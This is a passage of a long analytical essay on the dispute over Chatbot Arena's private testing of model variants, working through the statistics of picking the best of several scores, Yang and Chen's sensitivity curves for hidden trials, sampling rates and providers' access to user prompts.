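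Some of these attributions are much better supported than others. A model called "kronus" named Meta as its maker 73 times. Seven models, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", did so only 18 times in total, two of them just once each. Anyone can build on Meta's Llama models, so a model from another company might also name Meta. Arena's own experimental routers, which pass a user's prompt to another model, identified themselves as ChatGPT or a Google model, so the auditors had to attribute them to Arena by their names.

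The figure of 27 is probably about right. LMArena knew the true number, and the count of Meta's variants is not among the factual errors it listed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. If anything, the program probably missed some models, since one that ran for a few days at a low sampling rate might not have appeared in 150 battles a day. Meta was also preparing Llama 4 during this period, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted providers with fewer launches in those months.

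The number of candidates for any single release, however, was probably smaller than the provider's total. Meta was working on three Llama 4 models, and the code names of its 27 private variants do not reveal which model each belonged to. The audit links Google's ten private models to the release of Gemma 3, an open-weight model, but only one of the ten identified itself as Gemma. The rest named only Google as their maker and may have been versions of Gemini.

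Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before the period their data covers. On 14 November 2024, an experimental Gemini model took first place on Arena. A new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o displaced it on 20 November, and a second experimental Gemini model took the lead the next day. They argue that no company develops a new model in a week, so Google must have been testing several at once. That seems a fair inference about testing, but it does not establish that Google chose which model to release by its Arena score.

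### What a provider gains by picking the best score

The benefit of picking the best of several scores is easiest to work out when the variants are identical, because any difference between their scores must then be luck. Suppose a provider enters N copies of one model. Each has the same true score, and each measured score misses it by a random error with standard error σ. Let F(x) be the chance that one error is below some level x. The chance that all N are below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x), so the highest of several scores tends to exceed an ordinary one. If the errors follow the normal bell curve, the highest score exceeds the true one on average by

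gain = c_N × σ, with c_N = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. For two copies c_N is 0.56, and for ten it is 1.54.

When two models are equally strong, the win rate after n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√n points. That is 7.8 points after the 2,000 votes that Arena then required before announcing the score of a model tested before release, and 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

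| Identical copies tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain after 2,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17 points | 14 points |

The gain grows slowly with the number of copies. A provider that tests 50 copies instead of 10 gains another 0.7 standard errors.

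LMArena simulated identical submissions, starting from real Arena data, and estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Dividing 11 by 2.25 gives a standard error of 4.9, somewhat below the 6.3 in the calculation above. Ties may explain the difference, because a tie counts as half a win and so adds less scatter than a clear result. If 40% of votes were ties, the standard error would fall to 4.9.

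In an appendix to the audit, Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points for the same case using σ√(2 ln N), a common approximation that is too high when N is this small. The three estimates of 11, 14 and 18 points are close, so there was little to dispute about identical variants. Luck could give a provider with 50 of them a lead of about that size. A 14-point lead means winning 52% of battles instead of 50%, which few users would notice, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

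Arena also says that this bias "quickly goes to zero" as new users vote on the released model. The bias does shrink, but how quickly depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. Arena counted votes from the start of testing, so a released model's score included its lucky votes from that period. Suppose the best of 27 identical copies has a 16-point bonus after 2,000 votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, another 2,000 will halve the bonus to 8 points, and it will take 14,000 new votes to reduce it to 2. The bias is greatest on launch day, when the provider announces the model's rank and journalists report it.

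### Lucky variants and better variants

Providers rarely test identical copies. Their variants differ in training data or settings, and some really are better at winning votes. Each measured score is then the average of the whole group, plus the variant's true difference from that average, plus luck. If the true differences have a standard deviation of τ and luck has a standard error of σ, the winner's measured score exceeds the group's average by

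c_N × √(τ² + σ²).

Of this lead, a share of τ²/(τ² + σ²) is real and the rest is luck.

If 27 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points and each receives 3,000 votes, the best measured score will be about 42 points above the average variant. Roughly 38 of those points are real, and only 4 are luck. If the variants were identical, the best score would be 13 points above average, all of it luck. The more the variants differ, the less the winner's measured score overstates its own true score.

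Much of the dispute comes from using the word "bias" for both parts of the lead, the luck and the real difference. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues treat the whole lead as leaderboard inflation and stress that it does not vanish, however many votes arrive. Their arithmetic is correct, since with a true spread of 20 points, unlimited votes would remove only the luck. But the rest of the lead is a real difference in how often people prefer the model, as Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out. The note adds that helping to find the best model is part of a benchmark's job. Arena has the better argument on the narrow question of whether the published score describes the published model.

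The audit's objection about fairness still holds, though. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, A and B, in which A was weaker on average. A's provider tested several variants and published the best, while B's provider entered only one, and A ranked higher. The ranking correctly showed which of the two published models people preferred, but a reader would have wrongly concluded from it that A's provider generally makes better models. B's provider has little reason to complain if it knew that it could do the same and chose not to, but if it did not know, the ranking partly reflected familiarity with Arena's procedures.

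LMArena's claim that any sizeable boost "has to come from substantial model improvements" is true if an improvement means anything that wins more votes. Maverick's experimental version won votes with long, emoji-filled answers, and the version Meta released ranked 30 places lower. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observes that Arena's voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, whatever the quality of the underlying model. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, had grown suspicious because a Gemini model ranked far ahead of everything else but did worse in his own use, and because some small models with little knowledge of the world also ranked near the top.

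Researchers normally choose a model on one set of data and test it on another. Arena votes cast after a provider chooses a variant partly serve as that second set, because they are independent of the luck that helped the variant win. But they come from the same kind of voter, with the same tastes. A provider that picks the variant those voters like best will keep its advantage for as long as their tastes last, even if its customers want something else.

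### The 100-point simulation

The paper's most striking number, a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, was much larger than any of these. To simulate how the benefit grows with the number of variants, Singh and colleagues drew the true scores of up to 50 variants from a bell curve centred on 1200, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 runs. The 100-point gain appears in the main text of the preprint, but the appendix, referring to the same graph, gives 50 points for 20 variants.

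The two figures cannot both be right, because 10 variants yield 100 points only if their true scores have a standard deviation of about 65, whereas 20 variants yield 50 points only if it is about 27. *Feedback on Figure 7* attributes a third combination to the paper, 100 points for 20 variants, which would need a standard deviation of about 54. LMArena says it was working with the researchers to amend some claims, so the most likely explanation is that the researchers reran the simulation with a smaller spread and left an old figure in the text.

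Arena mainly objected, correctly, that the result depends entirely on the variance, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The simulation contains no battles or Bradley-Terry calculation and uses nothing from Arena's records. The larger standard deviation, 65, is also hard to believe for finalists in one company's development process. At that spread, two variants picked at random would differ by about 73 points on average, so the better one would win around 60% of their battles.

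The Decoder misreported parts of both sides' arguments. The 100-point gain came from a simulation that assumed the variants differed in strength, which is why the gain was so large. The article instead attributed it to controlled experiments with variants that barely differed. Cohere never ran such an experiment, and variants that similar could not produce a 100-point gain at any plausible number of votes. The article also said Arena objected that the simulation assumed variants of equal strength, but Arena's technical note criticises it for assuming that their strengths differed.

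The researchers had softened their presentation by the time the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In the conference abstract, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta and refer to "one provider" that tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that ranked second. The slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues keep the counts of private models and the simulated contest between two providers, but their text does not mention a gain in points.

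### Two tests with Cohere's own models

The auditors also tried the practice themselves in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that accepts images, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The team stopped at two copies to avoid taking up too much of the volunteers' time.

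LMArena objected that the paper left out the confidence intervals Arena had supplied. LMArena gives the scores as 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054, with margins of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. The paper gives the second score as 1052, and neither side explains the difference, which is too small to matter. The intervals correspond to standard errors of about 14 and 10 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(14² + 10²), or about 17 points, which is the same size as the gap the paper reports. Two identical models would score at least this far apart about a third of the time.

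LMArena is therefore right that the two scores agree within the stated error, as one would expect of identical models. But the purpose of the test was to find out how much luck alone could affect a score. A provider that kept the higher score would have gained about 8 points over the average of the two and moved past four competitors. LMArena's further claim that there is "no evidence that rankings would differ" is harder to accept. Arena ranks models by comparing whole intervals, and the upper ends of the two copies' intervals were at least 20 points apart. Any model whose interval began in that gap would have counted as better than one copy but not the other.

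The argument over simulations also overlooked the width of these intervals. They imply standard errors of 10 to 14 points, two to three times the 5 or so implied by Arena's estimate, presumably because these models had received fewer votes. At that size, the best of ten identical copies would gain about 18 points, compared with 7 or 8 under the assumptions behind Arena's estimate. Arena's figure of 11 points is reasonable for a well-sampled model, but the gain can be larger.

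Cohere also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been finalists in the company's internal tests, and each did slightly better on a different set of benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena's reply does not discuss this pair or give its confidence intervals. If the standard errors were the same as for the smaller model, the 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If both intervals were as wide as plus or minus 27, the gap would just miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Voters probably preferred one version, though the evidence is not overwhelming. The paper calls the two scores the "extreme ends" of those the models obtained. If that means the team compared the highest score of one with the lowest of the other, the real gap was smaller.

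These two versions are also the only public evidence on how far a provider's finalists differ. After allowing for luck, their 38-point gap suggests a standard deviation in true scores of about 24, close to the 27 behind the appendix's figure and far from the 65 behind the main text's. This is weak evidence because it comes from one pair at one company, and another pair could easily give an estimate of 5 or 40. Still, it suggests that testing about 20 different variants could possibly raise a provider's score by some tens of points, mostly through a real gain in votes rather than luck.

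### Was the practice public, and open to everyone?

Singh and colleagues call the testing policy "undisclosed" and "unstated". LMArena replies that the policy was not secret, because the rules for unreleased models had been online since 1 March 2024.

The old policy supports each side on a different point. LMSYS's text, as updated in May 2024, allowed a provider to test an unreleased model anonymously, receive the rating in private and withdraw the model before the test was complete. Anyone who read it could have known that private scores existed. But it described the steps for testing "an unreleased model", in the singular, and did not mention that a provider might test many at once, so most readers had no way of knowing about that practice. LMArena implicitly conceded the omission when it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants.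 It later added that statement to the policy.

The audit's term "retracting" is also a little misleading, because private scores were never on the public leaderboard. Arena treated a model as public once its provider released it, so a provider could hide a bad result only by not releasing that variant. This limits a company with one finished model, but hardly affects one that has two dozen similar candidates and intends to release only one.

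LMArena says that any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as companies such as OpenAI or xAI. The audit counted six for Cohere, three for OpenAI and one for xAI, which is broadly consistent with this. These counts make it difficult to argue that Arena reserved private testing for its favourites, since Cohere, one of the critics, got a generous share after asking.

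LMArena's comparison, however, leaves out Meta, which had 43 private models across the two leaderboards. Cohere had been on Arena since March 2024 but learned about parallel testing only in November, through a complaint about something else. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, and take this as a sign that Arena had told only certain providers about it. That is possible, but universities also release fewer chat models and may have had no variants to test. According to The Decoder, Arena has said that it tries to satisfy all requests "within our capacity", but it has not published which requests it received or turned down. Outsiders can therefore confirm that some providers used private testing much more than others, but they cannot tell whether Arena treated requests unequally.

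### The scores that stayed private

Arena's first reply, on X, said its policy guarded against selective reporting. The site published a score only for the model that a provider released, so a provider could not simply quote the best result from its tests. Willison found this reply disappointing because it did not address the central point, that a provider could still compare all its private scores, release the variant with the highest one, and leave the others unpublished. Arena's second statement, about factual errors in the paper, did not address this either. The Maverick case had also just shown that the policy did not reliably prevent even the selective reporting it was meant to stop.

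Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its provider had tested and their scores. Singh and colleagues asked for something similar, as well as a cap on private variants. In its longer response, LMArena argues at length that the effect on the ranking is small, but does not address the request for scores.

Knowing only the number of variants, a reader could multiply the published standard error by the matching value of c_N to see how much luck might have contributed. With the scores as well, the reader could separate luck from real differences. Suppose a provider tested 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, so that luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the actual standard deviation were 8 points, the winner would lead the average variant by about 16 points, about 10 of them from luck. If it were 25, the lead would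 be about 50 points, with only 3 from luck, and the reader would know that the provider had searched a wide range of models for one that Arena's voters liked.

This calculation would settle most of the dispute over simulations, and Arena already has the data needed to do it. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Readers can then see that the score may partly reflect luck, but not how many other variants the provider tried.

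## How many hidden trials a published lead can withstand

Operators rarely publish how many variants a provider tried, so an outsider cannot correct a score for the effect of picking the best one. Yang and Chen instead start from a published lead and calculate how many hidden variants the provider could have tried before the lead stopped being good evidence of a better model. Robert Rosenthal did something similar in 1979, when he calculated how many unpublished failures in researchers' file drawers it would take to overturn a published finding. Yang and Chen's answer also depends on how similar the hidden variants are, which outsiders don't know either.

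### A lead as the best of several tries

Suppose a provider scores k variants of a model, or siblings, on a fixed test and submits the best. The table shows its score next to that of one rival model, the comparator. If S_v is the score of sibling v and S_q the comparator's, the published lead is

M = max(S_1, …, S_k) − S_q.

Yang and Chen divide the luck in each score into parts. In units of one standard error, the scores are

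S_v = μ_v + √b · Z + √(ρ − b) · F + √(1 − ρ) · ε_v

S_q = μ_q + √b · Z + √(1 − b) · ε_q

where μ is a model's true score and the other letters Z, F and ε stand for independent draws from a bell curve. Z is luck that all models share, for instance because the test happened to contain easy questions, and it cancels out of the lead. F is luck that only the siblings share, perhaps because the questions suited their common training data. ε_v is sibling v's own luck. The correlation between two siblings' scores is ρ, and the correlation between a sibling and the comparator is b.

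Picking the best sibling can exploit only the last kind of luck. If all the siblings are equally good, the best score exceeds their true score by an average of c_k × √(1 − ρ) standard errors, where c_k is the factor for independent tries, or 2.00 for 27 of them. Uncorrelated siblings would therefore gain 2 standard errors, siblings with a correlation of 0.56 would gain 1.3, and those with a correlation of 0.86 only 0.75. Exact clones would normally give the same answers to the same questions, which leaves the provider nothing to choose between. (Cohere's identical copies got different scores on Arena because they met different users and opponents.)

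To judge a particular lead, Yang and Chen assume the worst case in which the provider has no better model: every sibling is exactly as good as the comparator. The chance of a lead larger than m is then

P(M > m) = E_G[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))^k],

where G is the luck that affects all k margins equally and E_G is the average over its possible values. As with independent tries, the kth power is the chance that every sibling stays below the level in question. If the result is 5% or less, the lead counts as evidence that at least one sibling truly beats the comparator. That sibling need not be the submitted one, but in the idealised model the same threshold also limits the chance of wrongly approving the submitted one to 5%.

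### A curve instead of a number

Each assumed ρ gives a largest k at which the lead still passes. Yang and Chen call the full set of these k values a sensitivity curve. They don't reduce it to one number because that would mean choosing ρ for models that nobody outside the company has seen.

Their main example is the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It led the nearest model from another provider by 2.61 standard errors of the difference, well above the 1.645 required for a single try. If every pair of siblings has a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead withstands up to 17 hidden variants. It does not withstand the 27 that Singh and colleagues counted for Meta on Arena.

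| Lowest correlation between siblings | Variants the lead withstands | The same, allowing for errors in the inputs | Independent tries equivalent to 27 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 | 4.8 |

The last column gives the number of independent tries that would require the same threshold as 27 correlated ones, if the correlation with the comparator is 0.5. The 27 siblings are equivalent to about 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how alike they are. The Bonferroni correction, a standard method that ignores correlation, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of tries. It always keeps the error within 5%, but for 27 close siblings it requires a lead of 2.90 standard errors when 2.31 would be enough.

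The third column matters for the example because an outsider has to estimate the lead's standard error and the comparator correlation from the winner's own answers, and these estimates may be biased in the winner's favour for the same reason its score is. Allowing for this cuts the number of variants the lead can withstand from 17 to 8. For it to withstand 27, the correlation between siblings would have to be at least 0.85, compared with 0.69 without the allowance.

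The assumed correlation has to be the lowest among all pairs, not the average. If a provider has 26 near-clones and one very different model, the average correlation between their scores is high, but the different model still gives the provider a separate chance of a lucky score.

### Finding a realistic correlation

Related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Meta models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong on Stanford's HELM tests. But the curve depends on the correlation between the scores the leaderboard ranks by, and the similarity of individual answers can be a poor guide to that correlation.

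Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. The correlation between two versions was about 0.90 when all the questions were pooled, but 0.46 for the plain average of the two test scores. MMLU is about ten times as long, so it dominates the pool, but GSM8K accounts for 91% of the sampling noise in the average. The versions had a correlation of 0.94 on MMLU and 0.40 on GSM8K, and weighting these by their shares of the noise gives 0.09 × 0.94 + 0.91 × 0.40, or about 0.45. Someone who applied the pooled figure to the average would greatly overestimate both the correlation between versions and the number of hidden trials a lead can withstand.

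The correlation of 0.46 assumes that MMLU's individual questions could have been different but its 57 subjects were fixed. If the subjects could also have been different, the correlation rises to 0.92, because the five versions are strong and weak in the same subjects. This is still not enough for the top model's lead to withstand 27 tries, because the correlation required also rises, from 0.69 to 0.86 before allowing for errors in the inputs.

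To get a rough idea of realistic correlations, the researchers measured 12 families of related models on the public leaderboard. The lowest correlation for any pair was 0.565, the source of the 0.56 in the example. They also trained 80 variants of their own. Families made by ordinary fine-tuning had typical correlations of 0.42 to 0.58, while a family trained on people's preferences between answers had 0.81 because that training changed the model less. A company choosing between lightly adjusted versions of a finished chatbot may be closer to the second case, but there are no measurements from private laboratories to confirm this.

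### Which leads survive

Most leads on the Open LLM Leaderboard were too small for hidden testing to matter. Of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models, 391 failed the significance test even assuming a single trial. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors, and 95% of the gaps were no larger than 0.78. The table shows the three gaps that passed and two from the leaderboard's second version.

| Version and rank | Lead in standard errors | Passes for one try | Passes for 27 tries, any correlation (Bonferroni) | Passes for 27 tries, correlation of at least 0.56 |
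|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 1st | 2.61 | Yes | No | No |
| First version, 2nd | 3.26 | Yes | Yes | Formula does not apply |
| First version, 3rd | 1.81 | Yes | No | No |
| Second version, 1st | 2.44 | Yes | No | No |
| Second version, 4th | 3.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The formula does not apply to the second-placed model because its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the comparator's, and the method cannot handle siblings that resemble a rival much more than they resemble each other. The third-placed model's lead fails with only three hidden variants. Yang and Chen also checked the top 30 gaps on the second version. Five passed when the test allowed for one try, and two passed when it allowed for 27.

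The 391 failures partly reflect how crowded the table was, with 395 models in the data. Shorter tables have a smaller share of unresolved gaps. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that four of the nine gaps among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro were too small for the test to detect reliably, or six of nine after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject. This standard was stricter than Yang and Chen's because it required a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that four to six of nine gaps were within the noise on ten-model tables with an AI judge, though the share depends on how closely matched the models are. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reports that close ranks were often unresolved on tests of AI agents too.

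In simulations for *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), correcting the winner's score reduced the inflation from picking the best model, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank. A reader should therefore first check whether a lead is larger than ordinary noise, and consider hidden trials only if it is.

### When the provider learns from the test

A lead that fails the calculation may still be real. Yang and Chen do not claim that any provider on these leaderboards tested in secret, and the figure 27 comes from a different platform. In public records of the first version, organisations submitted six models on average, and only 3.2% submitted 27 or more. These counts leave out any versions discarded beforehand.

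The calculation also assumes that the provider fixed its k candidates before seeing any test results, though it may then choose among them however it likes. The method's guarantee no longer holds if, for example, the fourth variant scores well because it uses more bulleted lists and the provider makes the next ten use even more. This is a serious limit because developers normally adjust models in response to test results. Yang and Chen could not verify that the provider had fixed its candidates in advance for any of the leads they audited.

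Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied a related problem with programs that automatically search for better prompts. They ran two such programs on eleven open-weight models and kept a shortlist of prompts for each. Choosing the best prompt and reporting its score on the same questions gave results on average 1 to 3 percentage points above the researchers' reference.

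That gap overstates the effect of luck because the reference is close to an average over the whole shortlist. A prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so some of the gap is a real advantage of the best prompt over the others. Another method in the same study gives a fairer comparison. It repeatedly chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, and its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than those from choosing and scoring on the same questions. But Xu and colleagues assume that the search is finished and the shortlist is fixed, so their guarantees do not cover the search.

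### Separate luck on Arena

On Arena, chance errors in the scores of models from the same provider are nearly uncorrelated because the scores come from different battles. Yang and Chen recalculated scores from 135,632 public battles and found correlations of −0.05 to −0.02 between these models, which is about zero after allowing for the way the calculation fixes the average score. They did not reproduce Arena's exact procedure, but the result is as expected when each model faces its own users and opponents.

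Hidden trials therefore weaken a lead more on Arena than on a fixed test. If two models have 3,000 votes each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 9 points. A provider with one candidate would need a lead of about 15 points to pass, or about 24 if it had picked the best of 27. In the recalculated ranking, the first-place model's lead over the second would pass if the provider had tried one candidate but not if it had tried 27, although both models came from the same provider. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick was in the top ten, but its lead over the next model was only 1.0 standard error, which was too small to pass even without hidden trials.

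*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a similar estimate of how much luck alone can add. Resampling 4,676 Arena battles gave an expected gain of 45 points for the best of 27 variants, but the median model had only 163 battles. At 3,464 votes, the median when a model launches on Arena, the projected gain is 10 points. The paper's discussion gives 56 points for Arena, a figure Yang and Chen repeat, but it comes from the small sample with an AI judge in place of human voters. Messing disclosed having worked at Facebook and having accepted a job at Google DeepMind.

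### Votes between near-copies

Siblings on Arena may have separate luck, but their answers are still alike, and this affects the votes when they meet each other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether the Bradley-Terry model predicts such votes correctly. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024 and added a multiplier κ for related pairs:

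log(odds that i beats j) = κ × (log s_i − log s_j)

The multiplier κ is 1 for unrelated models. The researchers estimated it at 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. With a multiplier of 1.37, a model with a Bradley-Terry win probability of 55% wins about 57% of battles, and one with a probability of 70% wins 76%. The larger Llama 3 model won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller one, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

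A likely reason is that two near-copies share most of their style, so a voter compares them on the few details that differ. If one is better on those details, it wins more consistently than it would against an unrelated model, where voters' tastes also affect the result. Near-copies also tie more often, in 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate for versions is based on 17 pairs and has a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76. This estimate excludes ties, and it falls to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win, as in Arena's own calculation. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.23 for versions, but with a wider interval, from 0.97 to 2.37.

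Correcting for related models hardly changes the ranking. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, and no model moved more than three places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The error matters mainly to a provider deciding whether a new version is better than the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many the provider collected.

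## Who receives Arena's votes and data, and which models are removed

Testing many variants on Arena also gives a provider data. A provider that runs its own model receives every prompt users send it and can keep a copy. The same users will later vote on the provider's next release. In the second half of their audit, Singh and colleagues examined who collects these prompts and whether training on them raises a model's score. They also counted the models that Arena had stopped showing and asked how their absence affects the ranking.

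### How a battle becomes data

Singh and colleagues name four factors that decide how much data a provider gets, including how many variants it has on the site, the sampling rate Arena sets, and how long Arena keeps a model in battles. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three. A retired model receives no data.

The fourth factor is who hosts the model. If Arena sends its prompts through the provider's own API, the provider sees all of them. If a third party hosts the model, the provider often has to rely on data Arena publishes, or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20% of the battles involving the provider's models.

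Cohere got far more prompts from Arena by hosting its own models than through Arena's data sharing. Its API logged 567,319 requests from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, 13 times the 43,729 battles that Arena gave it from a full year under the 20% rule. Each shared battle is more informative because it includes the user's preference, while an API request contains only the prompt. Cohere publishes its models' weights but also serves the models itself, so an open licence doesn't necessarily leave a provider short of data.

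### Sampling rates on the busiest days

The auditors measured sampling rates from the battles their program collected between January and March 2025. For each provider, they report the highest daily rate among its models, counting only days with at least 100 collected battles.

| Provider | Model | Battles that day | Peak sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "enigma" (private variant) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
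| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | "anonymous-test" (private variant) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | "gaia" (private variant) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| Cohere | "grapefruit-polar-bear" (private variant) | 18 of 165 | 10.9% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | "margherita-plain" (private variant) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

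For comparison, about 38 public models were still getting regular traffic that spring. If Arena had shown only those models, and shown them equally often, each would have appeared in 2/38 of battles, or about 5%.

The samples are small, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% intervals are about 25% to 44% for GPT-4.5 and about 1% to 8% for Reka's variant. The tenfold ratio still exaggerates the usual difference between providers. A peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. Google had about 25 models in the data and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high day. The peak for GPT-4.5 also came one day after the release date in the model's name, when a high rate is least surprising.

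The peaks in battles involving private variants are harder to dismiss. On 31 January 2025, the unreleased Google model "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles collected, and another, "goblin", appeared in 36. If the two never faced each other, Google's unreleased models took part in 58% of that day's battles.

### Arena's defence, and its published sampling method

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best models. In a post on its second anniversary, LMArena (2025) added that visitors want frequent access to the best models and early access to the newest, so it gives extra battles to both kinds of model. This also helps the scores of new models settle quickly.

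This explains much of the table. GPT-4.5 was new and came from a leading laboratory. Being new also seems to have helped models from outside the usual leaders, since Microsoft's small open model Phi-4 reached 12.6% in January. Reka's variant is harder to explain, because it was unreleased, like "enigma", yet its busiest day was only a tenth as busy as enigma's. Arena may already have known that the variant was doing badly, which would fit the defence, but only Arena has the scores needed to check this.

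The defence fits less well with the sampling method that Arena's own researchers had published. Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing each pair of models according to how much one more vote would narrow the uncertainty about their win rate:

P(pair) ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and v is the variance of its results. If two pairs have equally variable results, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up as one with 1,000. The rule therefore favours new models strongly. It also slightly favours close contests, whose results vary more. But it contains no term for a model's rank, so a leading model that had already collected thousands of votes against every rival would appear rarely. Arena's extra battles for new models agree with the published method, while its extra battles for leading models do not.

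Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena used this adaptive rule in practice, and they urged Arena to return to it. Using the rule instead of random sampling makes little difference to the accuracy of the ranking. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, random sampling needed only 5% more votes than the adaptive rule (17,200 against 16,400) to estimate the scores that determine the ranking equally precisely. The gap was larger for win rates between pairs of models, where random sampling needed 6,800 votes against 4,400.

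The rule would not have equalised the data between providers either. Every private variant starts with no votes, so a method that favours models with uncertain scores would give each one many battles at first, and a provider with 27 variants would get that extra data for all of them. The auditors also proposed a cap on private variants, which would do more to even out access to prompts.

Arena has since become less specific about its adjustments. In its April 2026 policy, Arena gave more frequent sampling of "new and/or leading public models" as an example. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the adjustments but drops the example. Both versions guarantee that at least 20% of battles involve only public models, which would allow unreleased models in up to 80%.

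### Shares of the data, and the dispute over open models

Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data by adding up the battles its public models had appeared in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8%, while the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley together had less than 1%. Arena had about 3 million votes at the time and each battle involves two models, so the auditors estimated that providers had received 6 million prompts in total. On that basis, OpenAI and Google each received about 1.2 million.

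That total is probably much too low. LMArena's anniversary post mentions "tens of millions" of battle pairings, so most visitors evidently read the answers without voting, and the providers received those prompts too. The shares leave out private battles, which understates the data going to Meta and Google in particular. They also count every prompt a provider's models answered as data the provider received, even when a third party hosted the model and kept the prompts. Both errors probably make access look more equal than it was.

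The two sides also disagreed about open models. LMArena accused the auditors of putting open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, when the official figure was 40.9%, and of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The auditors had in fact counted open-weight models separately, giving 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models and 29.7% to 83 open-weight ones. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's own number, with proprietary models making up the other 61.4%. Singh and colleagues kept the 61.4% figure in their conference slides later that year.

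Whether the two figures agree depends on what Arena's figure measures. The auditors counted appearances, two per battle, and found that 38.6% were by open models. LMArena wrote in its anniversary post that nearly 41% of battles involved an open model, which is a different quantity. If Arena paired models without regard to licence, the auditors' figure would mean that about 62% of battles included at least one open model. If only 41% did, open models would account for about 23% of appearances, a much worse position for them than the auditors found. Most likely, LMArena also counted appearances and worded the post loosely.

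About three-fifths of the data went to proprietary models, whose monthly share ranged from 54% to 70%. Whether that was unfair depends partly on the comparison, since proprietary models were also about half of the 243 public models. On average, each proprietary model received 0.52% of the data, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open-source one. Meta was among the four largest recipients despite publishing its models' weights, so a provider's size probably mattered at least as much as its licence.

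### Training on Arena data

The auditors trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters to find out whether the data is worth having. Each was trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, and they differed only in the share of examples taken from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

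The team tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's researchers had selected from real user questions. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to compare each answer with one from a reference model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, the exam-style test, which has little in common with Arena's prompts.

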